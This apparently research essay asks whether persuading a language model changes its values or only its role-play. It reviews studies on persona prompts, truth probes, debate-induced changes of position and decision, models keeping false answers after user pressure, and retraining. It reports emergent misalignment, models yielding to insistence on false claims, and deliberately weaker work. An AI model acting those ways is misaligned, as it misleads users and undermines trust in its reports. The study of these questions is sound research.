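If role-play produces a reorganization as reliably as a genuine shift does, the last fraction is 1 and the observation favours neither. The fraction could even be below 1 if models resembled Coppock and Green's participants, whose changes of mind hardly spread. To use invented percentages, if a genuine shift produced a reorganization 30% of the time and role-play did so 90% of the time, observing one would triple the odds of role-play over a genuine shift. The test would still rule out a local flip.

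The persona results don't quite show that an argument would work the same way. The Kross prompt includes an explicit statement that constructive tasks disgust him, which settles the ranking of most tasks in advance, whereas an argument about two budget plans doesn't cover the other three. The edited biography is closer to an argument, but its new sentence still names the interest that is supposed to matter.

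A persona also tends to come with preferences unrelated to the argument. An experimenter could measure the model's ordering under several personas beforehand, including one who already holds the user's opinion, and check whether the ordering after the argument has moved towards any of them on unrelated choices. For example, someone persuaded to support a moratorium on data centres has no reason to start liking different poems. This test would detect a broad change of persona but miss a narrow one, such as an assistant just like the usual one except that it cares more about welfare.

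### When the context is all that changes

One reply is that the distinction between playing a role and holding a value may be meaningless for a model. An actor has her own opinions to return to offstage, but within one conversation, a model's weights are fixed and it has only its context. If that context produces a consistent new ordering, it is unclear what else the model would need for the ordering to be genuine.

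Several philosophical accounts partly support this view. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) warns against taking talk of beliefs in simple chatbots too seriously, but allows that in some narrow contexts there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the model as a whole. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about the characters and holds that it may at least be useful to treat them as having desires that continue over a conversation. If the preferences belong to the character, it may be a mistake to ask what the model behind it prefers.

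Anyone who accepts this reply must also count the cheese prompt as a real, if short-lived, change of preference. Developers and users would then learn nothing useful from being told that a change is "genuine".

The reply can be tested, at least in part. An experimenter could give one copy of the model an argument, then instruct another copy to play someone with the ordering the first ends up with. If no further question, task or measurement could tell the two apart, there would be no point in drawing the distinction. There are already signs that prompted roles can be detected. When Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma, under the Kross prompt, what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play a sadist and named connection, learning and contribution. That is one published transcript, but it comes from the same persona that had reordered Gemma's choices.

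### Holding up under challenge

Another reply is that a genuine value shift differs from role play in how firmly the model keeps its new preferences. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory would narrow the gap between role play and authenticity. Within one conversation, how long the preferences last proves little by itself, because a persona prompt stays in the context as long as an argument does, so it is more informative to test whether they withstand a challenge.

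In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model believes the claims it makes in a role. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and collected false statements that each would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They inserted such a claim as the model's own statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also checked whether the model relied on the claim to answer a later question that depended on it.

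For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. The false claims in this case covered other subjects, including the denial of historical atrocities. The last column of the table comes from a truth probe, fitted to separate true statements from false ones. It shows how far the false claims' scores moved from the average for false statements (0) towards the average for true statements (1).

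| Training | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it | Shift in truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The 0.28 is for the claims about atrocities, which changed most. Models trained only on example answers defended true claims 64.9% of the time, so they weren't giving in to every challenge. They often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character, which suggests that a persona can keep its tone and identity even when a challenge makes it give up its beliefs.

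An equivalent test for values would challenge three copies of a model: one persuaded by an argument, one told to play a persuaded person, and one that held the position from the start. If the persuaded copy kept its whole preference ordering about as well as the third copy did, and the role-player did not, resistance would partly distinguish persuasion from role-play. But a role-player might also resist if its prompt described a stubborn character, and a person with sincere values will give some of them up for a good reason. The challenges should therefore include both doubt expressed without reasons and real arguments, and the persuaded copy should resist the doubt better than the arguments.

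### Signs inside the model

Prompting and light training changed what Sturgeon and colleagues' models said but barely changed the truth probe's scores. For facts, then, activations can apparently distinguish playing a believer from something closer to believing. The scores were also related to behaviour. Models defended statements scoring one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time, and defended those scoring one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time.

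Results from whole conversations suggest the opposite. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality probe on general questions and then replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B. After a conversation in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, the probe's scores for questions on that subject reversed, so answers it had scored as factual now scored as false. Scores for basic science hardly changed. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against machine consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of role-play, and warn that a probe fitted in one context may not mean the same thing in another.

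The two studies used different models, statements and ways of setting up the role, so they don't directly contradict each other. It may matter that in the replayed conversations the model appeared to have already made the disputed claims itself. The same is true of a chatbot that a user has argued into a concession, so Lampinen and colleagues' results are more worrying for a study of persuasion.

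Role-play is harder to distinguish from a genuine change in values than from a change in factual beliefs. A model playing Aristotle can say that the Sun goes round the Earth while its activations still represent the claim as false, because training fixed the fact independently of the role. The equivalent for values would be the assistant's preferences persisting under the evil persona, but Gilg and colleagues found no special trace of them. Their probe mostly followed whichever persona was active, so a change in its score after an argument would not show whether the model was convinced or was playing a convinced person.

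For this reply to work, researchers would need a measurement calibrated on cases where they already agree whether a model is role-playing a value or holding it. They might count values requested by a prompt as role-played and values instilled by training as held. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence that these differ. The assistant's probe carried over to personas that Gemma was playing, but not to a sadist that they had trained into Qwen's weights, where the correlation was −0.10. However, that comparison is between two different models, and a similar probe did carry over to eleven characters trained into the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

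Even a measurement that separated the two perfectly might only detect whether a value came from the weights or from the context. Any model persuaded in conversation would then look like it was playing a role, however good the argument was.

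## Whether shifted preferences govern action and outlast the pressure

If an argument has changed a model's values, the model's actions should change as well as its answers, and the change should last after the user stops pushing. Researchers have studied action and persistence separately, mostly through single answers. Nobody appears to have tested either on a whole preference ordering that changed during an argument.

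### Decisions after a debate

Geng and colleagues compare both a model's answers and its actions with and without an accumulated context. They first asked a model for its position on a question and for a related decision. The model then debated another model, faced one-sided persuasion, read a long text, or researched a subject on the web, and answered the same questions again. The debates and persuasion covered safety requests and moral dilemmas. The table shows how often models changed their position or their decision.

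| Model | Position, after debate | Decision, after debate | Position, after persuasion with facts | Decision, after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that shifts in behaviour align with shifts in stated belief, though only partially. But they report totals, which can't show whether a model changed its position and its decision on the same dilemmas. If $b$ is the share of cases with a changed position and $a$ the share with a changed decision, all that follows is

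$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1)\ \leq\ \text{share with both}\ \leq\ \min(a, b)$$

For GPT-5 after debate, $a + b$ is 0.953, so the share of cases in which both its position and its decision changed could be anywhere from zero to 40.6%. If the two changes were independent, it would be about 22%. Claude changed its decision more often than its position, so if both rates cover the same cases, it must have changed its decision but not its position in at least 15% of them. A count of the cases with both changes would show how closely the two are connected.

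It's also unclear how much action the decisions involved. In the published example of a dilemma, artists want to perform in a public square without permits for amplified sound and projections. One question asks whether the city should allow it. The other is supposed to measure behaviour, but it is almost the same question. It tells the model that it is a city official and asks what it would decide. A second model then reads the reply and judges which side the first model took.

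The published example with real tool calls comes from the reading experiments, so GPT-5's 40.6% may include few or no tool choices. In that example, a model working at a border checkpoint must approve or deny each applicant. It denied a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who wanted looser rules might have made the same decision under the existing rules.

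Some of the changed decisions may be ordinary variation between runs. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 1.7% of political topics but its decision on 9.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its decision on 23 to 33% of topics after reading each of 14 texts, whether the author was Marx or Burke. Its stated positions varied much more from text to text. Repeating the decisions without any research or reading in between would show how often they change anyway, but the reported results include no such control.

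Geng and colleagues also measured GPT-5 and Claude at intervals over two to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. Stated positions moved early and then levelled off, while decisions kept changing as the conversation continued. If an argument had revised a model's whole preference ordering at the start, both should have changed together. The delay could reflect a local change that the model's other choices slowly follow, or open-ended decisions becoming more variable as the context grows. The persuading model's style of argument made no significant difference to decisions. When it appealed to respected figures, Claude's stated positions changed least, at 15.1%, and its decisions most, at 43.9%.

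### One book and 51 topics

The debates can't show whether a shift spreads to other questions, because the model answers the same question before and after. The reading experiments come closer, because each model read up to 80,000 words from one political text and then took positions on 51 topics, from gun control to a nationwide TikTok ban. Grok 4 changed its position on 51% of the topics after reading from Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Across models, reading generally moved stated positions towards the politics of the text.

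The relevant passages don't seem to be the main cause of the shifts. In a smaller test with ten topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases both when it had the full text and when the 200 closest sentences were blanked out.

So a text can shift answers in a connected direction, even on subjects it barely discusses. This looks like spread, and it's much wider than anything Coppock and Green found when people read a newspaper article. However, the models answered "support" or "oppose" to separate policies, so nobody can check whether their new choices fit one ordering. The role-play objection also applies, because a model that continued in the book's voice would give the same answers. An experimenter could test this with a text that argues, in one consistent voice, for conservative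 conclusions on some topics and progressive ones on others. If the model's answers on other topics followed the author's reasons rather than one party's programme, the book's tone would be a poor explanation.

Persuasion can also change an agent's actions in ways unrelated to its new position. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with AI agents about controversial claims, such as whether people should protect their own privacy online without government mandates, then gave them unrelated work. After persuasion, agents doing web research took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more domains than in a baseline. When they wrote code, they finished faster and made larger revisions. But how easily an agent changed its stance did not reliably predict how much its behaviour changed. A view on online privacy gives an agent no reason to visit more websites when researching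 how to give up smoking, so this is better evidence that the earlier conversation affects later work than that a new preference does. A test of whether values govern action should predict the direction of a change in behaviour as well as check whether one occurs.

### Preferred outcomes don't improve a model's work

A model's preference ordering may predict only some of its behaviour, even when nobody has disturbed that ordering. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted the utilities of seven models with high accuracy, then tested whether the models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

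Each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 people far above saving one cockroach. Three other models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without knowing what was at stake.

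If the models cared about the outcomes the way people care about a prize, the entries written for the preferred outcome should have won more often. The experiment also included three other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the difference.

| Comparison | How often the first version won, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
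| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong urging to do well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no clear difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging improved it in 25. More than half of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison ended in a tie. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

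The harmful outcomes are a partial exception, since models wrote worse when success would lead to one. But the researchers chose these outcomes because models had probably been trained to avoid them, not because of how each model ranked them. The drop may therefore come from safety training and be unrelated to the fitted utilities.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that the preferences found by the elicitation method do not motivate models as equivalent preferences would motivate an animal. That seems right about effort, but values can affect behavior in other ways. A conscientious translator does her best whoever benefits from the fee, but she may still refuse certain clients or give to certain charities. The paper cites work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects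 on task performance were mixed or absent.

Choices don't always carry over between settings either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from standard one-off questions with preferences inferred from play in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff in the questions than in the games. The same was true of the environment, which all of the models weighted highly when asked and much less in the games.

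A fitted ordering is therefore best read as a summary of how a model chooses in one kind of situation. An argument that reorganizes the ordering might coherently change the model's forced choices without changing anything else it does. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure the model's advice, refusals or tool choices before the argument, keep only those that the original ordering predicts, and check whether they follow the new ordering afterwards. Without the earlier measurement, an unchanged action would be impossible to interpret, because the ordering might never have governed it.

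### After the user stops

In a new chat without memory, a model returns to its original preference ordering, however convincing the argument was. The more informative experiments therefore keep some of the conversation and change the rest.

Jeong and colleagues asked for a model's stance a final time after eight unrelated questions and answers. With a persuasive tactic, such as an appeal to authority or to evidence, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 63 to 69% of trials. Without a tactic, it still did so in 51.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tactics reduced the rate from 86.7% to between 66 and 81%, and almost none of its changes faded. A new stance that lasts through eight distractions may therefore have little to do with the persuasion.

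In a test closer to an argument that has ended, Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a user push repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdraw. The experiment used seven small open models and two sets of factual questions, which makes 14 combinations. Its main measure is the extra probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer $w$:

$$\Delta = p(w \mid \text{conversation after the withdrawal}) - p(w \mid \text{no pressure})$$

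If the withdrawal worked perfectly, $\Delta$ would be zero. On one set of questions, after an explicit request to ignore the earlier pressure, it was 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5 14B. Three other methods each restored normal answers in only two or three of the 14 combinations: having the user admit the claim was wrong, giving a stronger system instruction, and asking the model to check itself. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored them in 11, and deleting the pressure restored them in all 14.

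Persistence is an unreliable sign of conviction. The user insisted on a claim without giving a good reason, then took it back, and these models still leaned towards it. A model that keeps a new preference ordering after the user says "never mind" might be showing the same inertia.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) examined which part of a conversation keeps a false answer in place. A model first had to answer a factual question correctly in two wordings. A user then contradicted it, asserted a particular false answer, insisted, and appealed to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation, made copies with different parts removed, and asked the question again in each copy.

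For Llama 3.2 3B, they collected 46 such cases and compared four versions of the history:

| What remains of the conversation | Correct answers, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Removing the pressure clearly mattered for this small model, although only the difference between the first and third rows remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The matching differences for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model were not significant after correction. Larger models accessed through a hosting service mostly recovered without any editing. Of the 87 cases in which they had adopted a false answer, they answered correctly in 79 with the conversation intact and in 75 in a fresh conversation.

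Two models can also flip with similar ease but differ in how long they stay flipped. In the original experiment, Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer at similar rates, in 95.8% and 92.5% of eligible cases. But when the researchers asked again with the conversation still in place, Llama was correct 8% of the time and the DeepSeek model every time.

Dutta and colleagues tested two versions of 167 saved conversations. The first kept the false claims as assertions, along with the model's own false answer. The second kept the claims as quotations marked as unverified. Models repeated the false answer in 70 cases with the first version and 13 with the second, so a model may hold on to a claim partly because the conversation presents it as settled.

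### From facts to values

These results only partly apply to values. On a factual question, the experimenter knows the answer and has checked that the model knew it too, so the model's return to that answer counts as recovery. But a model that returns to its old preferences after a good argument might have failed to learn something.

Dutta and colleagues ran into this problem even with facts. When a model reversed its answer, they tried asking it again in two fresh conversations and having it give an answer only if the two agreed. This removed the two false answers out of 200 that had persisted. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations also omitted the correction.

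For values, it would make more sense to edit the pressure and the argument separately. Suppose the user who argued about the city's budget plans also repeated five times that the model must agree. The experimenter could make one copy of the conversation without the repetition and another without the argument, then measure the model's whole preference ordering in both. If the model was persuaded, its new ordering should appear only in the copy that keeps the argument. The opposite result would suggest the model had given in to insistence. If the new ordering appeared only when both were present, the result would be harder to interpret, since the repetition might only have drawn attention to the argument.

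This comparison doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, and it separates reasons from insistence better than waiting does. It still wouldn't exclude role-play.

### Retraining as a comparison

Researchers can also change a model's preferences by training it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased, and the change spread to scenarios outside the training. This is less surprising than spread from an argument about one pair, because the training covered many choices across the preference ordering.

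In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts, what she notices, how she explains events, and whether she tries. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions that expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

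They then tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The analysis covered five kinds of question that the training had left out, including how the model copes, what it remembers, and how it explains events. Before training, each belief accounted for a sixth of the choices on average. Training raised the trained belief's share by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, with increases for all five kinds of question.

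The trained belief accounted for about half of the choices on its own side, compared with a third under an even split. A general gloom or cheerfulness would have raised all three negative or all three positive beliefs together. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it raised "worthless" more, and the clinicians also confused those two most often. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations didn't produce the shift.

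The training also changed behaviour. When asked factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues report that the trained belief persisted when the model was given another role.

This study therefore found several signs of a wide change. Answers outside the training changed in a direction that a theory had predicted, and the change also affected unrelated work. The study doesn't establish a preference ordering, because choosing one of six replies in separate situations can't reveal a preference cycle. The training also contained no argument. The models learned to react as someone with the belief would, so a wide and lasting change is possible without persuasion.

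Wu and colleagues also tried describing the belief in a model's prompt. This made matching replies more common too, but the effect almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning the replies were to the description. Most of the trained models still showed an effect under a similar control. The prompted model may have been matching the text in front of it, while the trained models may have learned something more general. The analysis was exploratory, and a persona description isn't an argument, but the same check would be worth running on a model that has just lost a debate.

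In the mathematics of Dherin and colleagues, a context is equivalent to a small, temporary change in weights. Wu and colleagues also changed the weights, using small, low-rank additions to the network, but the similarity ends there. Training fits the change to hundreds of examples, and the change then applies in every conversation, with no messages to delete and no user present whom the model might be trying to please.

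Retrained models could help to check whether a test of persuasion is sensitive enough. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to give more weight to welfare, using examples that leave out the choices in the test, and persuade another copy in conversation. If the test didn't detect a reorganization of preferences in the trained copy, a negative result in the persuaded copy would be little evidence that its preferences hadn't reorganized.
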